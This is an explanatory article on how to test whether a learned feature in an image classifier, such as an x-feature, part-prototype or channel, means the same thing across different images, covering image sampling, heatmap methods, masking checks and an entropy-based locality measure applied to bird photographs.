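# Does a learned feature mean the same thing in every image? How to test the consistency of explanations across inputs

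## What it means for a feature to stay the same across images

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. It gives no reasons for the scores, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods to explain them. Many of these methods reduce a prediction to a few learned features and display each one as a coloured overlay on the photograph. The overlay shows where the feature is active in that photograph, but not whether the feature stands for the same thing in other photographs.

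The downy woodpecker is a small, clear case. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by a team at Oregon State University, prints the overlays of two features for this species. On males, one of them marks the red spot on the head. Females have no red spot, and there the same feature marks another area of the bird. The other feature marks much the same area on both sexes. Someone who had seen only males would have named the wandering feature "red spot" and been wrong about every female. (The team's diagnosis is that training had merged the red spot with other cues.)

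### Features and heatmaps

A neural network computes its scores in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, a layer's activations form a coarse grid over the image, perhaps 7 by 7 cells near the end of the network, with many numbers in each cell. A feature is any quantity, computed inside the network or from the numbers it produces, that has a value for every input. An explanation factor is a feature that an explanation method presents as one of the few reasons for a prediction. A heatmap, such as the overlay in the opening example, shows which pixels of an image a feature's activation comes from.

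The woodpecker features are x-features. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) attached a small network to one layer of a trained bird classifier and trained it to compress that layer's 4,096 numbers into five, called x-features. A weighted sum of the five recovers the classifier's score for one species.

A prototype is a learned vector meant to stand for one object part. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design, in which the network compares the prototype with every cell of the grid and takes the highest similarity as the prototype's activation. Stretching the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap.

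Other methods use the network's own channels as features. A channel is one of the numbers that every cell of the grid holds. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trace how much a single channel contributed to a prediction and which pixels that contribution came from.

Matrix factorisation can instead find combinations of channels. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) crops many images that the network assigns to one class, stacks the crops' activations in a table A, and approximates A by a product UWᵀ of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each column of W is a factor, and U gives the amount of each factor in each crop. For "chain saw", the factors seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

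A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Most work on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, but *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds them into an image classifier. All classes share one list of features, and a single "wheel" feature can be used for several kinds of vehicle.

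Qi and colleagues write that people prefer explanations of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". Their example is a European goldfinch, where golden feathers contribute 63.1 to the score and a red forehead contributes 15.2. Each contribution is the x-feature's activation times its weight in the sum. These figures describe one photograph, and the explanation applies to goldfinches in general only if B is the same thing in all of them. If B is golden plumage on one bird and a patch of background in another image, the weighted sum may still come out right, but readers can no longer use the explanation to predict what they will find in the next goldfinch image.

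There is some evidence that x-features keep the same meaning across images. When the Oregon team showed non-experts the heatmaps for five similar-looking types of seagull, the share they identified correctly rose from 56% to 72%. That gain would be hard to explain if the features' meanings varied at random from image to image, but it is compatible with a fair number of mixed features among the useful ones.

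### Same part, same content, same role

A feature can stay the same across images in three senses. It can mark the same object part, so that its heatmap falls on the head, for example, in every image. It can respond to the same colour, shape or texture, wherever on the object that appears. Or it can play the same role in the prediction, pushing the score of the same class in the same direction. These often occur together, but any one can hold without another, so showing one does not establish the others.

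A feature can respond to the same part of an object in every image but to different content within that part. For example, its heatmap might cover the head of every bird, while the feature responds to colour in some images and to the shape of the beak in others. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) found something close to this in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They trained ProtoPNet, the original prototype network, on photographs of 200 bird species, then altered the photographs one characteristic at a time (shifting the hue, warping the shapes, smoothing away texture, lowering contrast or saturation) and recorded how far the similarity to each prototype fell. For one prototype, shape mattered most overall, but some images matched it strongly because of hue, texture or contrast. A heatmap wouldn't show this difference. A single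 example patch doesn't help much either, because it can leave the viewer unsure whether the network is comparing colour or shape (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *This Looks Like Those*).

The reverse also occurs. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a red mark on its head, and found a channel that they named "red spot". It was among the most relevant channels at the head and the second most relevant at a red stripe in the tail feathers. This channel is consistent if judged by content, but inconsistent even within one bird if judged by part.

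A study of buttons by the same researchers shows that a feature can detect the same thing in two images but affect the classification differently. Two channels that respond to round buttons and one that responds to keyboard layouts are active on pictures of both remote controls and laptops. On the remote control, the round-button channels count in favour of the correct class and the keyboard channel counts against it. On the laptop, these effects are nearly reversed. A fourth channel is active on the remote control but contributes nothing there, though it matters a good deal for "typewriter keyboard". An activation heatmap can therefore look identical in two images even when the feature counts in favour of one class and against the other, or has no effect on the outcome.

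A feature can keep the same role while its content varies. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) discuss a classifier that detects "sun or dog". In principle, one prototype that encodes both would be enough. It would always mean "yes", but no one could tell from its heatmaps what it was a prototype of. The wandering woodpecker feature is a smaller example of this, if the team's diagnosis is right. Its role also stays the same when the part changes, since it can support "downy woodpecker" from the head of a male and from somewhere else on a female.

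The same part can also have two roles. Huang and colleagues show a Chipping Sparrow prototype that tends to match the wing, and the Field Sparrow has almost the same wing. ProtoPNet starts from the rule that a prototype raises the score of its own class and lowers the score of every other class, so a match on the wing is evidence for the Chipping Sparrow and against the Field Sparrow.

A part's role also depends on the rest of the picture. The Oregon team divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7-by-7 grids and searched for the smallest regions that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, even when regions could share at most one cell. The network can still classify such a photograph confidently without one of these regions, so a part that is necessary in one image may not be in another.

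None of this settles how finely to cut. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a feature that follows the blaze on a dog's face, a finer unit than the dataset's part annotations (human labels saying where an object part lies in an image), and another that follows ships' masts, which have no label. At the coarse end, *DisParQ* (2026), which introduces a recent method for learning part concepts without labels, sets its concepts beside those of a sparse autoencoder on photographs of birds. The DisParQ concept marks the same part, such as the tail or the head, in all five images shown, while the autoencoder's best match covers whole birds. A feature that covers the whole bird every time is perfectly regular in its way. It just isn't a part. (Five images illustrate the contrast; they can't say how often it holds.)

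Whether a feature has the same content across images also depends on how finely that content is described. In a widely used classifier, Achtibat and colleagues found that one channel responds to the faint white lettering of watermarks on photographs of safes, to the whiskers of pumas and to the threads of spiders' webs. The channel responds to one thing if we describe it as "thin white strokes", but to three if we go by the objects, which would make it polysemantic, the usual word for a feature that responds to several unrelated things. The choice of description matters in practice because, as Achtibat and colleagues warn, an engineer who deleted the channel to stop the classifier relying on watermarks might also damage its recognition of pumas and webs.

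*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple test in which users see a set of image patches that all match one prototype. If they can split the patches into at least two distinct groups of concepts, the prototype is not consistent. The test is good and demanding, but people could reasonably disagree about whether whiskers and webs are distinct concepts. It also catches only differences that are visible in the patches, so it would miss a change in the prototype's role.

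### Stability, faithfulness and retraining

Cross-instance consistency is the degree to which a feature corresponds to the same thing in different inputs, usually images of one class. It is easy to confuse with several related concepts because "consistency" and "stability" each have two meanings in the literature.

| Question | Term | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature pick out the same thing in different images? | Cross-instance consistency | Homogeneity or purity (Nauta and Seifert) |
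| Does it pick out the same thing in an image and a slightly perturbed copy? | Stability | Continuity (Nauta and Seifert) |
| Does the explanation reflect what the network computes? | Faithfulness | Correctness (Nauta and Seifert) |
| Does training again produce the same feature? | Reproducibility | Consistency (Nauta and Seifert); feature stability (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) |

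Huang and colleagues distinguish consistency from stability most clearly. A prototype is inconsistent if it lands on different parts in different images, and unstable if adding a little noise to an image changes the part it lands on. The woodpecker feature could be stable, returning to the red spot in every noisy copy of the same male, and still land on a different part in females. A prototype could also be consistent but unstable. Nauta and Seifert review an experiment in which image compression, and noise too faint for a person to notice, drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores, which could happen even to a prototype that finds the same part in every clean photograph.

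Faithfulness, which is easily mistaken for consistency, is how well an explanation reproduces the network's predictions. Qi and colleagues measured it by replacing the network's score for a species with the weighted sum of x-features and checking whether the predicted class changed. On test images of birds, it stayed the same 99.99% of the time. But a feature that mixes several meanings can pass this test as easily as one with a single meaning. The Oregon retrospective illustrates this with six images of one class. Three contain a natural feature A, the other three contain a natural feature B, and either is enough to identify the class. A single x-feature meaning "A or B" then reproduces every prediction.

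Making an explanation more faithful to the network doesn't make its features more consistent across images. In the FaCT model, the contributions of the features add up to the class score, and the contributions of the pixels add up to each feature's activation, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues still needed a separate measure of whether a feature responds to similar patterns across images. The two aims may even conflict. If the network itself combines unrelated cues into one number, an explanation that separates them into tidier features would misdescribe the computation.

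A feature is reproducible if it appears again when training is repeated. Most of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Reproducibility seems to be much lower in larger autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 features, and 54.5% when it had 32,768.

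A feature can be perfectly uniform across inputs and still not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of them. The features that almost never reappeared often responded only to a fragment of a word, a capital letter or a punctuation mark. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, against 11.3% for the features that nearly always reappeared. A feature that activates on one fixed string of letters is about as consistent across inputs as a feature can be, but the next training run may not contain it. Reappearing in every run also doesn't show that a feature represents a single cue, because a training objective that favours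 merging two cues could merge them each time.

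## Choosing the images and producing the heatmaps

Before measuring cross-instance consistency, researchers need to choose which images to examine and how to find the pixels that a feature's activation comes from. Either choice can decide the result. A feature with two meanings looks consistent if every chosen image shows the same one, while heatmaps that mark the wrong pixels make even a feature with a single meaning look inconsistent.

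### All images, top images or a spread

The images should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to train the classifier or the features. As Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, finish training by replacing each prototype with the network's activations for the closest image patch, usually from the training set. The prototype therefore matches that image perfectly, which is no evidence about what it matches in other images.

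A tester can use all the held-out images of a class, only those that activate the feature most, or a sample spread over all levels of activation. Using all of them is the safest choice, and it is often practical. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), people grouped and named the heatmaps of x-features. The study used twelve bird species with 44 to 60 images each, and its interface displayed the heatmaps for every test image of a species.

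Looking only at the top images, a quick and very common method, makes features seem more consistent than they are. A feature that responds to two cues will rarely respond to both equally. If the red spot of the male downy woodpecker activates the wandering x-feature more than the female cue does, the top ten images will all show males, and the feature will seem to detect only red spots. The top images may also resemble each other for reasons largely unrelated to the feature.

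The best demonstration of this comes from a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most and looked for a pattern.

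The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a football club's plans for a stadium. In those from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who saw only one collection could have named the neuron confidently, but the three names would have had nothing in common.

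To find out how general this was, annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons examined, against 14% of the random sets. But a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The researchers also tried directions chosen at random, each of which mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and both annotators found patterns for 82% of those. So a pattern among the top ten is poor evidence that the model uses the quantity for anything at all. (The sample is small and comes almost entirely from BERT's last layer. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same.)

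Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Second, neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be about similar things, so the top ten share a topic whether or not the neuron encodes it. Third, people see patterns too readily; one annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of all top places, but the illusion persisted without these outliers.

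The same study also used a better sampling method. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron and word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. The smaller figure is still far above chance, so some directions do keep a meaning across all four, but the top ten sentences could not have shown which ones.

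For images, the equivalent is to sort the images in a class by the feature's activation, divide the sorted list into five groups, and draw the same number of images from each. If the heatmaps fall on the head in the top group and scatter in the others, the feature's meaning is consistent only at its highest activations.

### The dataset behind the images

Changing the dataset alters the apparent meaning of image features too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the same methods to explain one classifier twice. The classifier was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They changed only the probe dataset, the collection of labelled images on which an explanation method observes the classifier. The two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

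They labelled 123 neurons with NetDissect, a method that names a neuron after a concept that strongly activates it. For 60 of the 123, the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, produced very different names. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal, and neuron 384 went from "washer" to "bicycle". Other names barely changed, such as neuron 9's, which was "plant" with one dataset and "potted plant" with the other. Polysemantic neurons could account for some of the disagreement, but when a neuron's name from one dataset was tested on the other, the neuron usually scored below NetDissect's threshold.

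A second method, TCAV, learns a direction in the network's activations for each labelled concept. The directions learned for the same concept from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions still separated images with and without the concept reasonably well within their own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

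They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. The two recommendations are compatible because they test different claims. The first test is best done on held-out images from the classifier's own dataset, which show whether a feature is consistent on the kind of images the classifier normally handles. A second dataset then shows how far the result extends. If a "red forehead" feature passes on one collection of goldfinch photographs and fails on another, the results support only the claim that it means "red forehead" in photographs like those in the first.

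### Subgroups and images that barely count

Even within one dataset, a random sample can miss subgroups of a class. Suppose one in ten photographs of a species shows a female. A random sample of five images will contain no females 59% of the time, and a sample of twenty will contain none 12% of the time. Since *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes mergers like the woodpecker's as "quite ubiquitous" in the Oregon experiments, it makes sense to deliberately choose equal numbers of males and females, of perched and flying birds, and of front, side and back views. Testers should then report the result for each subgroup as well as the average, because the average mostly reflects the most common subgroup.

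Images where the feature hardly affects the class score should be left out. A heatmap method still produces heatmaps for them, but these are often noise, and including them makes a good feature look erratic. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used a simple rule to exclude them. For each image, they ranked the positive terms in the weighted sum that gives the class score by size, and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of the positive total.

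If the five features contribute 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 90% of the total of 10. The rule therefore keeps this image when testing those two features and drops it when testing the other three. Across the twelve bird species, the average number of features kept per image ranged from 1.22 for the Northern Fulmar to 2.93 for the Green Jay. Keeping all five features for every image would have given 3,455 heatmaps, and the rule left 1,502 of them, or 43%.

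The rule judges a feature by its share of the total, so large contributions from other features can exclude it. If the largest contribution in the example were 40 instead of 6, it would exceed 90% of the total by itself, and the rule would drop the feature contributing 3 even though that feature had not changed. The rule also ignores evidence against the class because it counts only positive terms. The report should give the number of dropped images for each subgroup, because a feature that the rule keeps in nearly all males and almost no females may be perfectly consistent but explains only males.

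### Three ways to produce a heatmap

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues drew their heatmaps with excitation backpropagation, a method from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The method starts at one unit of the network, such as an x-feature, and gives it a probability of 1. It then divides that probability among the units in the layer below that feed into it, and repeats the division layer by layer. If unit i has probability P(i), a unit j below it receives the share

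P(j | i) = aⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ,

where a is a unit's activation, w is the weight of its connection to i, and the sum covers only connections with positive weights. Units with negative weights receive nothing. The probability of j is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it, P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i)P(i).

For example, if a unit is fed by three others with activations 2, 1 and 4 and weights 0.5, 1 and −0.3, the first two products are both 1, so those two units each receive half the probability. The third unit gets no share because its weight is negative, even though it lowers the unit's value by 1.2, more than either of the others raises it. The method stops at a chosen layer, adds up the probabilities of all channels in each grid cell, and displays the result over the image. The maps are coarse and cover large areas when it stops high in the network, and become finer the lower it stops.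 It doesn't continue to the pixels because it needs non-negative numbers, and pixel values can be negative once the network has subtracted the average.

The probabilities in a map add up to a fixed total, so the map shows where the activation comes from but not how much of it there is. A barely active feature can produce as vivid a map as a feature that dominates the score, which is a good reason to apply the 90% rule first. A map can also mark things that many units share. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the map of an imaginary "non-elephant" unit with all the weights reversed, which left mostly the elephant.

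Prototype networks display a simpler kind of heatmap, the upsampled activation map, which is a grid of similarities stretched and smoothed to cover the image. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. ProtoPNet then marks the area with the highest values, usually the top 5% or 10% of pixels. ProtoTree keeps only the cell with the highest similarity and sets the rest to zero before stretching the grid.

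The third way requires a special kind of network. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and sets negative results to zero. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues build FaCT from B-cos layers, which have no biases. Each output is the product of the input x with a weight vector w of length 1, multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between them:

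output = (w·x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1).

B is a fixed number above 1, so an output is large only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For any particular image, the cosine is a number that can be folded into the weights. The layer then computes W̃(x)x, where the matrix W̃(x) depends on the image. A stack of such layers multiplies the input by the product of their matrices, which is also a single matrix. The encoder of FaCT's sparse autoencoder also has no biases, so it can be included in this product. A feature's activation is therefore exactly a sum with one term per pixel value, and the heatmap shows those terms. Unlike the maps from excitation backpropagation, these heatmaps reflect the size of the activation, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues base a consistency score on them.

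A pixel with no contribution can still influence the output, even though the contributions add up to it exactly. For example, if B is 2, w is (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The decomposition assigns all 1.8 to the first number and nothing to the second. But if the second number were 0, the cosine would be 1 and the output would rise to 3. The heatmap divides up the activation that occurred and doesn't show how the activation would change if part of the image were missing.

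### How upsampling marks the wrong pixels

Upsampling assumes that a cell's value comes from the pixels underneath it, but those pixels are only part of the cell's receptive field, the area of the image on which its value depends. Receptive fields grow with every layer, and Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that near the end of a deep network, a cell's value may depend on the entire image. They add that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

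They give an example from ProtoTree in which the upsampled heatmaps mark tree branches, both in the prototype's own image and in the test image. A user would conclude that the network recognises the bird by its perch. Two methods that trace the similarity back to the pixels show that the network was also using the bird. Such errors were common enough in their tests on birds and cars to create what they call "a false sense of bias". The same errors would corrupt a test of consistency, because a feature that uses the same bird part every time would fail if its heatmaps wrongly marked the background in some images.

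Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's activation depends on pixels outside the region marked by its heatmap. For each test image of a bird, they took the most active prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its upsampled heatmap. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps calculated to lower the prototype's activation as far as possible. If the activation depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would not change.

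They measured how far the box moved (one minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to the total area they cover), what share of its activation the prototype lost, and how many more prototypes of other classes ranked above it. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two later related models, TesNet and ProtoPool, and averaged the results over three training runs of each.

| Network | Movement of the box | Activation lost | Rival prototypes that overtook it | Classifier's accuracy, before and after |
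|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |

ProtoPNet's prototypes lost nearly a quarter of their activation even though the marked region was unchanged. TesNet did much better, and Sacha and colleagues think this is because of how it measures similarity, since removing its special training terms made little difference. ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% when they built it on an older network with narrower receptive fields. The backgrounds in these tests were designed to lower a prototype's activation, so the figures show how much the rest of the image can matter in the worst case. The typical effect is presumably smaller.

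Training can reduce the problem. The researchers covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, and penalised the network when removing everything outside a heatmap's marked region changed the heatmap. ProtoPNet's loss of activation fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered images did not drop, but ProtoPool hardly improved. Retraining also produces a different classifier with different features, so it doesn't help someone who has to test the features of an existing one.

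*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) changes how the heatmap is drawn. It calculates each cell's exact receptive field and paints the cell's similarity over all of those pixels, using the larger value where fields overlap. This is more faithful than stretching the grid, but it would mark everything in a network whose receptive fields span the whole image. The paper's networks therefore need fields of moderate size, and their accuracy also suffers when the fields are too small or too large.

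### Deletion and insertion

The group that used excitation backpropagation for x-features came to doubt it, concluding in the Oregon retrospective that the method "was not always reliable". It had scored highly on the pointing game, which tests whether a heatmap lands on the right object. But later research had suggested that heatmaps of this family tend to follow strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them. The object has the strongest edges in most photographs, so such a heatmap does well on the pointing game anyway. This is a problem for a consistency test because, if the beak has the sharpest outline on every bird, heatmaps that follow edges will land on the beak every time, even for a feature that responds to something else.

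The group therefore turned to deletion and insertion, two checks that change the image itself. Both rank the pixels by their heatmap value. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the classifier's confidence at regular intervals. Insertion starts from a baseline image with almost no information and adds the pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is right, confidence falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The area under each confidence curve is the score.

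Deletion scores can mislead more easily than insertion scores. When the Oregon researchers searched directly for the mask that lowered confidence most, they tended to find masks that broke up the important regions without covering them. A classifier is reliable only on images like those it was trained on, so a few oddly placed holes can lower its confidence for reasons unrelated to the parts they hide. A good insertion score is less likely to occur by accident, because the inserted pixels have to be enough for a confident prediction, so the group gives insertion more weight. For the baseline, it recommends a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because the network may react to the sharp borders of grey or black patches. It also checks that the network's confidence on the fully blurred copy is close to zero.

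The group's own heatmap method, iGOS++, raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at fine resolutions by optimising for insertion as well as deletion. Resolution mattered in practice when the team examined a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. A popular coarse method highlighted the chest, but the finer heatmaps sometimes highlighted characters printed in a corner of the image. The team confirmed that the network could diagnose some patients from a printed character alone.

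### A check to run before measuring anything

The Oregon group used deletion and insertion to track the model's confidence in a class. Tests of cross-instance consistency should instead track the activation of the feature itself, because confidence can stay high after the right region is gone if a second region is enough to identify the class. Xu-Darme and colleagues made this change for prototypes. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap, up to 2% of the image to keep it close to a natural photograph, and recorded the similarity to the prototype. Methods that trace similarity back to the pixels were more faithful than upsampling.

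A short version of the test is enough to decide whether a set of heatmaps is usable. For each sampled image, you blur the marked region, run the network again, and note how far the feature's activation falls. You then do the same with a region of equal size elsewhere on the object, because blurring any part of the object may lower the activation a little. Finally, you blur everything except the marked region and note how much of the activation remains.

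If masking the marked region lowers the activation much more than masking the other region, and the marked region alone preserves most of the activation, the heatmap marks the right pixels. If masking the marked region has an effect but the region alone preserves little of the activation, the feature also depends on its surroundings, as ProtoPNet's prototypes do. If masking the marked region has no more effect than masking the other, the heatmap is usually at fault, and the tester should try another heatmap method before drawing conclusions about the feature.

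An exception occurs when a bird shows both wings and the heatmap marks only one. A prototype's activation is the highest similarity anywhere on the grid, so after the marked wing is masked, the other wing supplies the highest similarity and the activation hardly changes. Redrawing the heatmap on the masked image reveals this, because the marked region moves to the second wing.

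## Measuring how many labelled parts a feature covers

If the heatmaps mark the right pixels, a tester can compare them with part annotations, most simply by counting the parts that each feature's heat covers. Qi and colleagues based a measure called locality on this count and used it to judge x-features without asking people. They needed an automatic measure because small changes in the training settings can easily produce thousands of different explanations, far too many for user studies.

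Locality works reasonably well for comparing explanation methods. It doesn't measure cross-instance consistency, because a feature that covers two parts in every image can get the same score as one that switches between those parts from image to image. The same heatmaps and labels contain enough information to distinguish the two features.

### Training the x-features

Qi and colleagues train a separate explanation network for each of 200 bird species. Each network reduces one layer's 4,096 numbers to 800, then to 100, and finally to the five x-features. They use five because additional x-features didn't improve the results and got a weight of zero in the sum. They train each network on 50 photographs of its own species and 8,000 of other species, which leaves only 8 to 10 photographs of the species for testing.

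If the network only had to reproduce the class score, one x-feature could copy the score and explain nothing. The training therefore minimises a sum of three terms (plus the usual penalties on large weights):

(1/M) Σₘ (v·Eₘ − yₘ)² + β (1/K) Σₖ log(1 + cQₖ) + η × (average cos² over pairs of x-features).

The first term is for faithfulness. M is the number of training images, Eₘ holds the five x-features for image m, v holds their weights, and yₘ is the classifier's score for the species. The constants β and η set how much the other two terms matter.

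The second term penalises reconstruction errors. A further part of the network is trained to rebuild all K = 4,096 numbers of the layer from the five x-features, and Qₖ is the average squared error for the k-th number. Much of the layer has nothing to do with the species in question, so Qi and colleagues put the error inside a logarithm, with a constant c. When cQₖ rises from 1 to 100, the penalty rises less than sevenfold. Training can therefore leave large errors in the numbers that are hard to rebuild and reduce the errors in the others.

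The third term keeps the x-features different from one another. It compares the activations of each pair over all the training images and penalises pairs whose activations rise and fall together. Qi and colleagues give an example of a plain network without reconstruction in which two of the three x-features had very similar heatmaps and only one of the three was positive.

None of these terms compares an x-feature's heatmaps across images. Training doesn't directly reward an x-feature for highlighting the same part in different images, so someone has to check afterwards whether it does.

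### From a heatmap to a number of parts

The birds come from CUB-200-2011, a Caltech collection of 11,788 photographs with a box around each bird and the locations of 15 parts. Each location is a single pixel, the median of the points that five annotators chose. A part that is hidden in a photograph has no location.

Qi and colleagues draw the heatmap of an x-feature with excitation backpropagation and divide every pixel's value by the total, so the heat in each image adds up to 1. The simplest measure, the heat at each labelled pixel, gave sensible values for small parts such as the beak but failed for wings, because the labelled pixel lies in the middle of the wing, while the x-features' heat lies mainly along edges.

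They therefore divide the box around the bird into 15 cells by assigning every pixel to the nearest labelled point, which produces a Voronoi diagram. This method doesn't need outlines of the parts, which the dataset lacks, and it also counts heat that falls just outside the bird. All heat outside the box goes into a sixteenth cell called "context", which shows how much the x-feature relies on the surroundings.

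Adding up the heat in each cell would favour wings and tails, whose cells are large and contain a lot of background. To correct for this, the 2017 preprint by Qi and colleagues weights each pixel by its closeness to the labelled point. Heat exactly at the point counts in full, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows. (Context has no labelled point, so its heat presumably counts in full, which would give it more influence than any part of the bird.)

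The result for one image is a list of 16 amounts. Qi and colleagues average these lists over the images of a species and divide by the total, which gives each part p a share qₚ. Locality is the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σₚ qₚ ln qₚ.

Entropy (H) is a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If all the heat falls on one part, H is 0. If it falls evenly on k parts, H is ln k, so e^H equals k. For uneven shares, e^H is roughly the number of parts that matter. With 90% of the heat on the head and 10% on the wing, H is 0.325 and e^H is 1.4. The maximum H for 16 cells is ln 16, or 2.77.

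A feature can have low entropy without responding to the object. An x-feature that responds only to the water behind a duck has all its heat in context, so its entropy is 0, the best possible score. Testers should therefore look at the shares as well as the entropy. The 90% rule for choosing images applies here too, since every heatmap is rescaled to the same total.

### Results for birds and rooms

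Qi and colleagues compared the x-features with several alternatives on all 200 species. The table's last column gives their faithfulness, the share of test images whose predicted class stayed the same.

| Source of the heatmaps | Locality | Approximate number of parts | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-features | 1.97 | 7.2 | 99.99% |
| Same kind of network, without reconstruction | 2.44 | 11.4 | 100.0% |
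| Same kind of network, rebuilding the whole layer | 2.20 | 9.0 | 99.98% |
| Network trained only to rebuild the layer | 2.12 | 8.4 | 69.28% |
| A few units selected from the layer | 2.11 | 8.2 | 71.53% |
| All units of the layer, averaged | 1.97 | 7.2 | – |
| One heatmap for the class score | 2.57 | 13.0 | – |

The heatmap for the class score covers about 13 of the 16 cells, or most of the bird, while an x-feature covers about seven. The reconstruction term seems to account for much of the difference, since the network without it reached only 2.44. Two of the alternatives came fairly close to the x-features on locality but changed about 30% of the predictions. Features that don't reproduce the classifier's decisions can't explain them, even if their heatmaps are compact.

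An explanation could also have a low count because it leaves out regions the classifier needs. Qi and colleagues checked for this on 30 randomly chosen species. They kept only the pixels with at least 5% of a heatmap's highest value, filled in the rest with an algorithm that guesses missing parts of an image, and ran the classifier again. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.3% when they kept the regions from the five x-features, and to 67.4% when they kept the region from the class heatmap. So the x-features together retain most of what the classifier needs. The comparison with the class heatmap is less convincing, because five heatmaps may leave more of the photograph visible than one.

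The x-features and the individual units of the original layer have almost the same average locality. Qi and colleagues conclude that the x-features are nearly as local as this layer allows, because many of its units already represent several parts. That is plausible, but the units' average doesn't establish a limit, since some units must be more local than average and a combination of units might be more local still.

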